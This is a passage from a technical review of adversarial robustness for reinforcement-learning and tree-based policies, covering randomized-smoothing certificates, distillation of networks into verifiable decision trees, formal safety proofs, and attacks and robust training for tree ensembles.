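More noise lowers B/σ, but it also makes the agent play worse, which lowers p. If the budget is 1 and an agent succeeds 98% of the time with σ = 0.5, its guarantee is 0.52. Doubling σ improves the guarantee only if the agent still succeeds more than 85% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve the formula without assuming more about the game or the policy. Their worst case is a one-step game in which the policy checks whether a single input is below a threshold. This policy is a tree with one test, which is about as readable as a policy can be. The proof doesn't depend on the policy's internal structure, so a smoothed tree and a smoothed network with the same success rate under noise get the same guarantee. A readable policy's possible advantage is that an owner who knows where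 the thresholds are can calculate what an attacker could do, but smoothing doesn't use that knowledge.

### From a probability to a return

The theorem covers any yes-or-no result, so applying it to many return thresholds gives a bound on the average return. Suppose a smoothed policy earns 0, 100 or 200 in each episode, with at least 100 in 98% of episodes and 200 in 80%. Its average is 100 × 0.98 + 100 × 0.80 = 178. With B/σ = 1, the two probabilities under attack are at least 0.85 and 0.44, according to the table, so the average is at least about 129.

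The true probabilities are unknown, so the defender estimates them by playing many episodes and subtracts a margin for error. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the standard margin for a whole distribution of returns is about 1.4 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks with a total, undiscounted reward. The policies for Pong, Freeway and Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) were trained with DQN, and the one for mountain car with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions. Pong ended after one goal, usually about 100 steps, and Freeway after 250 steps. Mountain car gave a reward of 1 if the car arrived within 999 steps and 0 otherwise. On Pong and Cartpole, at some attack budgets, the smoothed agents' guaranteed average return under any attack was higher than the undefended agents' average return under one particular attack, which used its budget only at steps where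 a wrong action would greatly reduce the return.

The smoothed agents did much better against an actual attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. A smoothed agent is hard to attack because the attacker can target its average response to noise, but the agent acts on a single random draw of that noise, which the attacker cannot predict.

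Kumar and colleagues also found that an undefended Cartpole agent was far more vulnerable when it received the last five observations (20 numbers) than when it received only the latest one (four numbers). They suspect that the extra inputs make the network more complicated and so easier to attack. A simpler explanation is also possible. In their setup, a false observation stays in the agent's memory until it drops out of the window, so against the five-observation agent, a single change counts once against the attacker's limit but influences five decisions.

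Kumar and colleagues had to make the Atari games slightly random. Otherwise, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, which would make it perfectly robust to altered observations but useless anywhere else.

### Where the guarantee runs out

Kumar and colleagues could not certify anything useful for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has scored 21 goals. Attacking 21 rounds as heavily as a single round requires √21, or about 4.6, times the total budget, while the amount of noise the agent can tolerate stays the same. At B/σ = 4.6, the formula turns a probability of 0.98 into less than 0.01. The bound must also hold for games in which one early mistake ruins everything that follows. A round of Pong hardly depends on the one before, so the real damage from a small perturbation is limited, but the formula does not account for this.

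The smoothed Policy B has the same problem. An attacker who shifts x by 0.02 at each of 1,000 steps has a total budget of 0.63, about 32 times the noise, so the formula guarantees almost nothing. The true worst case is 96.5.

High-dimensional images make a useful guarantee even harder to get. Huang and colleagues' original attack changed every pixel by up to 0.001. For a new frame of 84 by 84 pixels, that is an L2 change of up to 0.084, or up to 0.84 over a whole 100-step round of Pong. Bringing B/σ down to 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.84 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which would hide almost all of the game from the agent. Wu and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 to 0.03 suited most of their Pong policies. At 0.03, B/σ is 28. The certificate is therefore no help against one of the oldest attacks in the literature, although adding the noise may still help.

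### Certificates for single actions and for a tree of episodes

CROP, by Wu and colleagues, gives the attacker a separate L2 budget ε at each step. To certify single actions, it adapts the classifier method to Q-values. For each action, the agent averages the Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation, and it takes the action with the highest average. CROP computes the certified radius with the classifier formula, replacing the label shares with these averages, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1.

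The certified radius is small when the best actions have similar Q-values. If the two best actions score 0.60 and 0.50 and σ is 0.1, the radius is about 0.013, even before allowing for sampling error. With the 10,000 copies that Wu and colleagues used, the two Q-values have to differ by at least 2.4% of the whole Q-value range before any radius can be certified. Processing those copies took 2 to 9 seconds per decision on a graphics card, which is too slow for most real controllers. More noise increases the radius for a given difference in Q-values, but it also brings the Q-values closer together, so each policy has a best amount of noise.

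That amount depends heavily on the game and on how the policy was trained. On Freeway, policies trained in the ordinary way did best with σ around 0.1, and even then their radii were small. RadialRL, which trains a network to reduce an upper bound on its loss under attack, reached an average radius of about 1.6 at σ = 1. Changing one pixel from black to white has an L2 size of 1, so this radius covers two such changes but not three. Policies trained with Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty passed a radius of 2.0 at σ = 4. On Pong, all the certified radii were much smaller.

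To bound the return, Wu and colleagues first treat the whole episode as one input, as Kumar and colleagues do. Their bound on the average return is too loose to use, because when ε√H equals σ, it allows an attack to lower the average by 80% of the range between the lowest and highest possible returns. Their bound on the median is better. In the same case, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack. Wu and colleagues' proof does not cover adaptive attackers, but the bound holds against them too, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem leads to the same figure.

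CROP's other method for the return deals directly with the weak states. It extends the action certificate to a list of every action that an attacker with budget ε could induce in a given state. Then it searches:

1. Start from a fixed initial state and list the actions the attacker could induce there.
2. Try each of them in the simulator, and repeat from each state that results.
3. When every branch has ended, take the lowest return found. No attacker within the budget can do worse.
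4. Raise ε to the next value at which some new action becomes possible, and extend the tree.

A state with a small radius now adds a branch to the search instead of voiding the proof. The proof holds even if the attacker adapts, because the search covers every choice the attacker could make. The table gives some of the certified returns for 200 steps of Freeway, where the agent earns a point for each crossing.

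| Training method | Budget ε per step | Noise σ | Certified return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3 |
| Smoothness penalty | 0.001 | much larger | 1 |
| RadialRL | 1.2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| RadialRL | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| RadialRL | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| RadialRL | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0 |

In every pair, more noise gave a lower certificate, though across the whole range of budgets more noise usually helped against stronger attackers. Over a wide range of ε, the certified return exactly equaled the return the policy earned under a gradient attack, so neither the proof nor the attack can be improved for those budgets. On Pong, the search found non-zero certificates only for small budgets and little noise. Policies that earned the same return under attack sometimes had very different certificates, so an attack alone is a poor basis for choosing between them.

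The search requires a lot of computation. If the attacker can induce either of two actions at each of 20 steps, the search has about a million branches. Some runs took four or five days, and Wu and colleagues searched only the first ten steps for Cartpole and a highway-driving task. The method also requires a deterministic simulator that can return to an earlier state, and its result holds only for the starting state of the search.

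The search as a whole also has lower statistical confidence than each action certificate, which holds with 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues give the confidence of the whole search as 0.95^N, where N is the number of explored states in which an attack could succeed. With 14 such states, it is below one half. Requiring 99.99% confidence in each state would largely fix this, but would make the allowance for sampling error about 1.75 times as wide.

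### Winning back the lost return

Smoothed agents often play badly even when nobody attacks them, because the noise hides details they need. Training with the same noise helps but does not solve the problem. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) introduces two training methods for smoothed agents, S-DQN for discrete actions and S-PPO for continuous ones. Under the strongest attack tested, S-DQN agents earned 2.52 times as much reward as the best earlier smoothed agents and 2.70 times as much as the best robust agents without smoothing. For S-PPO, the ratios were 1.80 and 1.58. These rewards were measured against particular attacks, and a large ratio is easier to achieve when the earlier agents earned little.

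The same work also introduces an attack aimed at smoothed agents and concludes that earlier tests overestimated their robustness. This suggests that at least some of the gap between certified and attained returns came from weak attacks, which would partly answer the question Kumar and colleagues left open.

Training can also aim at the certificate itself. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, start from a formula for the largest total budget at which a smoothed agent is still certain to average a return of ξ:

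radius = σ × [ Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(ξ / r) ]

Here r is the lowest return seen in testing, and p is the probability, after allowing for sampling error, of earning at least that much. If r is 100 and p is 0.98, the agent is guaranteed to average at least 85 against an attacker with a budget of about σ, or at least 50 against one with a budget of about 2σ. For a given policy, the guaranteed return falls as the attacker's budget grows, so only a better policy can raise the guaranteed return and cover a larger budget at the same time.

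Gradient ascent cannot maximise this radius, because p comes from counting episodes. CAMP therefore maximises an approximation built from the radii at individual steps. Training a single Q-network to do this would distort its estimates of future reward, so CAMP uses two networks. One learns Q-values in the usual way, and the other is trained both to imitate the first network's choices and to enlarge the radii. Wang and colleagues report certified returns that are, at best, twice those of policies trained only with noise.

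With CAMP as its defence, Peng and colleagues' StarCraft marine had a 6% success rate against hostile bystanders. This result is consistent with CAMP's guarantee, which covers only bounded changes to the observations, because the bystanders changed the true state.

Later certificates cover more kinds of attacks and goals. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average return when the attacker perturbs either observations or actions, with perturbations measured in L2 or other norms. But a guaranteed average still allows some episodes to go very badly. In the earlier example, the agent could meet the guaranteed average of 129 while earning nothing in about 15% of episodes. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) therefore certifies expected utility, which can give more weight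 to the worst outcomes. In its experiments, which include a problem of when to replace ageing machines, some aversion to risk during training raised the certified bound. Too much lowered it again, because the policies became so cautious that they gave up return that was not at risk from any attacker.

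## A decision tree that plays Pong: what verification proved

A program can read a decision tree's thresholds, which smoothing does not use, and calculate exactly where the action changes. If it also has equations for the environment, it can calculate what happens next. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that distils a trained network into a tree to make these calculations possible.

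### Copying a network into a tree

The simplest way to distil a network is to record its games and fit a tree to the states and actions in them. But the tree will sooner or later make a small mistake and reach a state that never came up in the network's games, where it has learned nothing. An older method, DAgger, deals with this by collecting the states that the tree itself visits. VIPER does the same and also weights each state by how much a mistake there would cost. For Pong, each round went as follows:

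1. Play ten games with the current tree. (The first round uses the neural policy instead.)
2. Record the action that the neural policy would take in each state visited.
3. Add these states and actions to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the whole collection, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
5. Fit a new tree to this set with CART, a standard procedure that chooses one threshold test at a time.

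After 80 rounds, VIPER keeps the best of the trees. The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V\*(s) − min over a of Q\*(s, a)

Here Q\*(s, a) is the neural policy's Q-value for action a, and V\*(s) is the return from the action it chooses. The weight is how much return the worst action would lose. Suppose the Q-values for up, stay and down are 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69 while the ball is far away, and 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 just before it reaches the paddle. The weights are 0.02 and 1.4, so VIPER is 70 times as likely to pick the second state. For networks that output action probabilities and have no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities instead.

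The weighting comes from an exact formula. Over an episode, the tree's return falls short of the neural policy's by the expected sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), taken over the states the tree visits and the actions it chooses there. The number of disagreements can be a poor measure of this shortfall. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that has a large prize down a side exit near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The neural policy walks left and takes the exit. A policy that always goes left disagrees with it only at the exit but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns almost as much as the neural policy.

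"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" proves a bound on the lost return for a version of the method with a convex training loss. Fitting a tree does not meet that condition, so VIPER does not have this guarantee. But the weighting did make the trees much smaller. The smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score in Pong had 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for DAgger.

Lin and colleagues' attacker chose when to attack using a similar gap, between the policy's most and least preferred actions. VIPER thus makes the tree most accurate in roughly the states where such an attacker would attack. However, choosing the right action in the true state does not indicate how far that state is from the nearest threshold.

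### How to calculate an action radius

Each leaf of a tree covers a box, the set of inputs that pass all the tests on the way to it. This small tree has three:

```
if x ≤ 0: move left
otherwise, if v ≤ 1: stay
otherwise: move right
```

At x = 0.3 and v = 0.6, the tree's action is to stay. An attacker who wants a different action has to move the reading into one of the other two boxes:

| Target box | Change needed in x | Change needed in v | Distance in the L∞ norm |
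|---|---|---|---|
| Left: x ≤ 0 | 0.3 | none | 0.3 |
| Right: x > 0 and v > 1 | none | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The nearer box is 0.3 away, so the action radius is 0.3. In general, for a box that runs from lᵢ to uᵢ in input i,

distance to box = max over i of max(lᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − uᵢ, 0)

radius = min over all boxes with another action of the distance to the box

The distance is a maximum because the L∞ norm measures only the largest change. For example, if the attacker starts from x = −0.3 and v = 0.6, it reaches the right-hand box by raising x by 0.3 and v by 0.4, which is a distance of 0.4.

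Bastani and colleagues set up the same calculation for each leaf as a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. The paper prints "max" in this program, but finding the nearest point requires a minimum. As printed, the program would have no finite answer, because any larger perturbation also satisfies the constraints.

### The Pong tree and the network it was compared with

The tree's inputs were the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), all extracted from the screen. It imitated a DQN, a neural policy that played directly from pixels. Both scored a perfect 21; the DQN's score was an average over 50 games.

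Bastani and colleagues calculated the tree's action radius at five random states. The radii ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each took just under 2.9 seconds to compute. For comparison, they trained a separate network on the extracted quantities and checked it at the same five states with Reluplex, a solver for neural networks. Reluplex can only check whether a perturbation up to a given size changes the action, so they ran it four times per state with different sizes to find the radius to within 0.1. This took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states, and the fifth had not finished after an hour.

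The paper compares the tree and the network only on these times. It reports no radii for the network, so the experiment shows that the tree was easier to check, but not which policy was harder to fool. Also, no one attacked either policy over a whole game.

The tree's radii are also hard to interpret because the L∞ norm treats an error of 1 in the ball's position and an error of 1 in the paddle's jerk as equally large. Suppose positions are in pixels and the other quantities come from subtracting successive positions. If the program that reads the screen misplaces the paddle by one pixel in a single frame, the jerk is wrong by up to 3 over the next few frames. That is more than the largest of the five radii, so a one-pixel error might change the action in any of these states if it pushed the jerk across a threshold. The calculation does not cover attacks on that program.

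### A proof that the paddle never misses

An action radius covers only one decision. Proving something about a whole game requires equations for how the game's state changes, and Bastani and colleagues had none for Atari Pong, so they wrote a simpler version in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball bounces without friction, the paddle moves along the bottom, and the state consists of five numbers. A network trained on this game survived all 250 steps in each of 50 test games, and so did the tree that VIPER extracted from it, which had only 31 nodes.

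The proof that a tree never loses shows that the game keeps returning to a safe condition. If the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it must be back there within a fixed number of steps. The screen is 20 units high and the ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so a trip down and back takes at most 40 steps. The action is constant within each leaf's box, and the ball and paddle then move by linear rules, so the claim can be written as one formula of linear inequalities, with 40 copies of the game's rules and of the tree. A general-purpose solver, Z3, searches for a starting state that breaks the claim. If none exists, the claim holds for every starting state in a continuous range, which testing alone could not establish.

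Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the decision tree moved the paddle back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail in this case, so the fault probably came from distillation, though nobody could rule out other faults in the network.

Because the policy was readable, Bastani and colleagues could study the failure and find a region where the tree took a clearly bad action. They added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. Making the paddle one unit longer also fixed the failure. After either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the paddle never misses.

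### From ten steps to 200, or forever

Bastani and colleagues proved much less about cart-pole. They used a version in which the cart moves to the right while keeping its pole up, and a tree with a single test earned a perfect return. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics.

In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023), Schilling, Lukina and colleagues replaced the single long formula with a calculation that follows a whole set of states at once:

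1. Start with a region that contains every possible starting state.
2. Cut it along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece has one action.
3. Calculate a region that certainly contains everywhere each piece can go before the next decision.
4. Repeat with the new regions, and check that none of them touches an unsafe state.

The third step also covers the time between decisions. A drone could leave its safety corridor and return before the policy takes its next reading, and a proof that checks only the moments when the policy makes a decision would miss this.

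| Task | Nodes in the tree | What the proof covers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 5 | The pole stays close to upright forever | 15 s |
| Mountain car | 9 | The car reaches the top within 132 steps | 7 s |
| Acrobot (a two-part pendulum), two trees | 7 and 9 | The free end reaches its target height | 101 s and 113 s |
| Quadrotor (a drone) | 177 | The drone stays in its corridor and reaches the goal | 84 s |

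The paper's running text gives longer times for some of these, including 6.5 minutes for the drone. The cart-pole proof holds for unlimited time because the calculation eventually produces no new states.

The slides that Schilling and colleagues prepared for the paper print a five-node cart-pole tree:

```
if angle ≤ −0.014: push left
otherwise, if angular velocity ≤ −0.201: push left
otherwise: push right
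```

With the pole upright and still, its action radius is 0.014, or about 0.8 degrees if the angle is in radians. A small radius is expected here, because any rule that balances a pole with pushes of fixed strength has to switch direction somewhere near upright. The policy can still balance the pole forever, just as Policy C in the four-cell world had a small radius and lost nothing.

Schilling and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a tree-controlled system ever reaches a bad state, even when the state moves in a very simple way. The question is decidable over a limited time span, but the number of pieces may multiply by the number of leaves at each decision. Three leaves and 25 decisions could give about 850 billion pieces. In practice, most regions fall entirely within one leaf, and the amount of computation depends mainly on how often a region straddles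 a threshold. The team could not verify a cart-pole policy that starts with the pole hanging down.

These proofs assume that the tree observes the true state at every decision, so they don't yet cover observation attacks. Extending them would be simple for a tree. If an attacker can shift each input by up to ε, the tree may take a leaf's action in any true state within ε of that leaf's box, so the program would enlarge each box by ε before cutting. The result would cover every attack within that limit, as CROP's search does, but for a whole region of starting states and without sampling error. However, enlarging the boxes would also produce many more pieces, and memory is already the bottleneck.

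### Perfect scores and hidden failures

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, tested how far a ten-step proof can be trusted. They used VIPER to extract 21 trees for standard cart-pole, with leaf limits ranging from 2 to 128, and tried to prove that each would keep the pole up and the cart on its track for 200 steps. They could not prove this for any of them, and for 20 of the 21 they found actual starting states from which the tree fails.

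Three of these trees had an average return of at least 490 out of 500, and all three passed a ten-step check. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure. A near-perfect average return is therefore weak evidence about the worst case, even when the reward measures exactly that kind of failure. These failures do not contradict the balancing-forever result, which concerned a different tree and only the angle of the pole.

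VESPA also uses the failures to repair the tree. It traces each unsafe region back some number of steps (ten for cart-pole) to states where the policy could still recover. Half of the new training episodes then start from those states. The trees for this experiment came from SYMPOL, which trains trees directly with PPO. A control group went through the same cycle of training and checking but started every episode in the usual way.

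| Result | Before repair | Repaired with failures | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: average return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: runs proved to reach the goal from every start | none | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Much of the improvement came from training further and keeping only the trees that did at least as well on the check as before. Using the failures made the process faster. On cart-pole, two rounds with them achieved as much as ten without. No cart-pole tree reached the full 200 steps, because the checker ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs. The loss of return on cart-pole may be because training episodes ended at step 200, while test episodes lasted up to 500.

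A proof can fail even when the policy is safe, because the regions in the calculation are slightly too large. König and colleagues checked this for mountain car and found a real failure in 98.6% of the starting regions that they could not prove safe. The oversized regions are therefore rarely the reason a proof fails, at least on a task with two inputs.

### What it costs to check a network

The Reluplex times are from 2018, and network verifiers have become much faster since then, so the gap between three seconds and ten minutes or more does not reflect current tools. Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem, though. Each unit in these networks either passes its input on or outputs zero, and an exact solver may have to consider both cases for each one, so every added unit can double the work. A tree with 769 nodes has only 385 leaves to check.

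Proofs about whole episodes make this worse. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes the same single-formula method for networks, which requires one copy of the network for each time step. Toy Pong would need 40. The alternative, as with trees, is to go forward a few steps at a time, which makes each calculation smaller, but errors accumulate and make the regions too large.

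The drone task allows a rough comparison of verification times. In 2019, another team verified the original neural policy by dividing the starting region into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. Schilling and colleagues verified the distilled tree for the whole region at once in a few minutes. The two proofs used different software and concern different policies, so not all of the difference is due to the tree.

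Trees also have a disadvantage in verification. As Schilling and colleagues point out, a network usually gives similar actions in similar states, which keeps a set of states together as it moves. A tree can give opposite actions on either side of a threshold, so the set splits and its parts move away from each other. Verification is still easier for small trees on tasks with few inputs, but this advantage could shrink for a large tree whose action changes often.

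A policy also doesn't have to be readable to be verified. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) verify policies that combine the outputs of many trees. Hardly anyone could trace such a policy by hand, but a solver designed for tree ensembles can analyze it.

### Why trees are hard to train directly

Distillation limits a tree to what its teacher does. When Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a cart-pole policy brings the pole back to rest, they found that neither the network nor the tree copied from it did, so they had to distil a tree from a classical controller instead. Training the tree directly on the reward would avoid this dependence, but Kohler and colleagues examined why this so often fails, as it did on the four-cell world.

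They describe growing a tree as a larger game. On each turn, the learner either makes a test, such as "is x ≤ 1?", or takes a real action, after which it forgets the answers to its tests. For the result to be a tree, each choice must depend only on the answers so far. At the top of the tree there are no answers yet, so the learner must make the same choice in all four cells. The problem is now partially observable, meaning that different states look identical to the learner. A choice that suits one state may be bad for another, and changing the action at one leaf changes how often each state reaches the other leaves. Finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

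In most runs, the learner learned a tree with no tests, which takes the same action everywhere. To check that partial observability was the cause, Kohler and colleagues made a version of the task in which the agent's actions don't affect the next state, which reduces it to ordinary classification. The same algorithms consistently found the best tree for this version.

Kohler and colleagues' negative result concerns trees whose shape is learned during training. Fixing the shape in advance and learning only the tests and actions works better, as with SYMPOL's cart-pole trees, which had an average return of 496. For now, Kohler and colleagues recommend either imitation or trees of fixed shape. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) builds trees by systematic search, which requires neither a teacher nor a formal model of the environment.

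Imitation has its own problem, which they also show in the four-cell world. All actions in the goal cell are equally good, so one perfect teacher may go left there and another down. The first teacher uses three different actions, so a tree with a single test, which has only two leaves, cannot copy it exactly. VIPER almost always found the best one-test tree when the teacher broke such ties at random, but did worse when the teacher always took the first action on its list. In principle, the weighting should prevent this, because no action in the goal cell is a mistake and the cell therefore has zero weight. But the teacher's Q-values are only estimates, so the weight may not be exactly zero in practice.

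### When a tree is too large to read

Bastani and colleagues also distilled a policy for the simulated robot HalfCheetah into a decision tree. The tree achieved a return of 4,014, close to the network's 4,189, but it needed 9,757 nodes, far too many for anyone to understand as a whole.

Smaller trees lose much more performance on such tasks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) limited distilled trees to 1,024 leaves, which is still a lot to read. The limit barely lowered scores on simple tasks, but the HalfCheetah tree scored 5,023 compared with its teacher's 8,898, and the Walker2d tree scored 1,815 compared with 3,917.

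Ringer and Tokic then removed branches, starting with the least visited, and kept each cut only if the return stayed above a set limit. In a moon-landing task, cutting a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered its return from 237 to 206, though results varied widely between episodes. This kind of pruning could make a policy easier to attack, because it first removes the branches that ordinary play rarely visits, and an attacker can lead the agent into the unusual states those branches handle. They measured return only in ordinary play, and used the number of leaves as their measure of readability without testing it on readers.

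Much of a tree's size comes from testing one input at a time. "Move up if the ball is above the paddle" compares two inputs, and an ordinary tree can only approximate that comparison with a staircase of thresholds, which probably accounts for some of the Pong tree's 769 nodes. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) allows each test to use a weighted sum of inputs, so one test can compare the two heights. Each leaf holds a small linear formula for the action, which suits continuous motor forces. The paper reports good performance with few parameters on nine control tasks.

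The action radius of such a test is still easy to calculate. If the ball is 4 pixels above the paddle, an attacker has to report the ball 2 pixels too low and the paddle 2 pixels too high to change the action, so the radius is 2. With several tests in a row, the leaves are no longer boxes, and finding the nearest one takes a linear program of the kind Bastani and colleagues used. A shorter policy like this is easier to read and can still be checked exactly, but its radius is no larger than its rule allows.

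## Decision trees under attack

Bastani and colleagues calculated action radii for their Pong tree but did not attack it. Direct attacks on trees come from research on classification, where a tree sorts inputs such as web addresses or handwritten digits into classes. Most of these attacks target ensembles, which add up the outputs of a few to a thousand trees. Nobody could read a large ensemble as a whole, so these results apply only partly to a small tree policy.

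### An exact attack on tree ensembles

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, looked for the smallest change to an input that changes an ensemble's answer. This is the classifier's version of the action radius. For one tree, the box calculation finds it quickly. In an ensemble, every tree cuts up the space differently, and the answer depends on the sum of all the leaves that the input reaches. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, and they hand it to a solver as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers:

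1. Each threshold test gets a variable, which is 1 if the altered input passes the test and 0 if it does not. Tests on the same feature have to agree, so an input that passes x < 2 must also pass x < 3.
2. Each leaf gets a variable too. Exactly one leaf per tree has the value 1, and it must be the leaf that the test results lead to.
3. The values of the chosen leaves must add up to the wrong answer.
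4. Among all the combinations that meet these conditions, the solver looks for the one that needs the smallest change to the input.

When the solver finishes, the attack it returns is the smallest possible. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) therefore uses this method as the strongest white-box attack.

Kantchelian and colleagues tried it on 784-pixel greyscale images of handwritten 2s and 6s from MNIST, a standard collection. They compared seven models, including an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and a random forest of 80 independently trained trees. The boosted trees and a small neural network each misclassified 0.25% of test images, and the forest misclassified 0.20%. On 100 images that every model classified correctly, the two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool, whether the researchers counted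 the changed pixels or measured the change in the L1, L2 or L∞ norm.

The comparison slightly favours the neural network and one other model, a support vector machine. Kantchelian and colleagues could not use the exact method on these two, so they used gradient and other searches that can miss the smallest change, and both models may be less robust than they appear. But the trees also ranked below three models that the solver could attack exactly, two of them simple linear rules, so their poor result does not depend on this difference in method.

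The same researchers then trained a new ensemble to resist attacks. Before fitting each tree, they added an altered copy of every training image, with up to 28 pixels changed to mislead the ensemble built so far. The attacker had to change more pixels to fool this ensemble than to fool any other model. However, it was easier to fool than the original ensemble when the changes were measured in the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

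### Why missing gradients do not protect a tree

Gradient attacks tend to fail against trees whether or not the trees are robust. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) shows how misleading these failures can be. Its targets include boosted trees that detect phishing sites from 48 features of the web address and page. One attack, ZOO, estimates the gradient by nudging a feature and measuring how the model's score changes. Most nudges leave the input in the same leaves, so the estimate is close to zero and the attack moves almost at random.

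Rajhans and Khawarev averaged the model's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Under ZOO, the average was 0.98, about the same as without an attack. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, it was 0.36. Giving ZOO more queries made no difference to the boosted trees. These are single runs on 300 test examples, and the two attacks used different numbers of queries, but such differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

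An attacker who has access to the trees can do better than random changes. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes an attack that starts from any input that already fools the ensemble and moves it closer to the original by switching one tree at a time to a different leaf. Each switch crosses a whole region where the ensemble's output is constant. The table compares this attack with others on an ensemble that recognises ten digits, with 200 trees for each digit. The last three attacks use only the ensemble's outputs.

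| Attack | Change found, as a multiple of the smallest possible (L∞) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 1 | 375 s |
| Leaf by leaf | 2.07 | 0.24 s |
| Cube | 4 | 4.42 s |
| HopSkipJump | 8.36 | 1.8 s |
| SignOPT | 13.93 | 3.7 s |

Testing this ensemble only with SignOPT would overestimate its robustness by a factor of about 14. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) instead replaces the hard thresholds with smooth ones so that it can use gradients to find the attack.

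*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the smallest input change that alters a single tree's decision can be computed exactly, without such a search, in time proportional to the number of nodes. The same calculation makes a small tree easy to check and gives an attacker the best possible perturbation for any one decision.

### How robust training chooses a test

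The standard way to grow a decision tree is to pick, at each node, the test that best separates the classes in the training data, regardless of how close the examples lie to the threshold. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with ten points. One test classifies 80% of them correctly, but all ten lie so close to its threshold that an attacker could make every answer wrong by moving them slightly. Another test classifies only 70% correctly, but moving the points by up to the same distance cannot lower its accuracy.

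Their robust training method chooses the second test. It gives each candidate the score it would have after the attacker has done its worst:

robust score(j, η) = min over all allowed changes to the examples of score(j, η)

Here j is the feature, η is the threshold, and the attacker may move each example by up to ε in every feature. Only the examples within ε of the threshold can change sides. With n of these there are 2ⁿ combinations, too many to try, so the version for boosted trees checks just four. Suppose a test separates ten examples perfectly, five on each side, but two on each side lie within ε of the threshold:

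| Attacker's move | Examples classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Leave everything in place | 10 |
| Put all four close examples on the left | 8 |
| Put all four on the right | 8 |
| Make the close examples swap sides | 6 |

The robust score of this test is 6. A test on another feature that classifies eight examples correctly, with none close to its threshold, scores 8, so the program chooses it. The real method scores a test by its training loss rather than by the number of correct answers. For single trees, the program instead looks for the move that leaves the two classes most evenly mixed.

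Chen and colleagues measured the results with Kantchelian and colleagues' exact attack. The table gives the smallest L∞ change that makes each model misclassify an input, averaged over inputs, with every feature on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and data | Features | Accuracy: ordinary / robust | Smallest change: ordinary / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, breast cancer | 10 | 94.2% / 94.8% | 0.173 / 0.463 |
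| Single tree, diabetes | 8 | 74.7% / 68.8% | 0.060 / 0.203 |
| Single tree, ionosphere | 34 | 92.9% / 98.6% | 0.096 / 0.358 |
| 20 trees, diabetes | 8 | 77.3% / 78.6% | 0.047 / 0.114 |
| 80 trees, cod-rna | 8 | 96.5% / 88.0% | 0.034 / 0.054 |
| 60 trees, ijcnn1 | 22 | 98.0% / 95.9% | 0.031 / 0.037 |
| 1,000 trees, digits 2 and 6 | 784 | 99.8% / 99.7% | 0.064 / 0.315 |

Robust training roughly tripled the distance for single trees. For the digits, it raised the distance from about 16 grey levels to about 80, out of 255, with almost no loss of accuracy. Training against changed pixels had backfired on this same task. Chen and colleagues suggest that this older method failed because it attacks the ensemble built so far, so the earliest trees are never trained on the later attacks and remain as weak points. Robust splitting protects each tree from the start.

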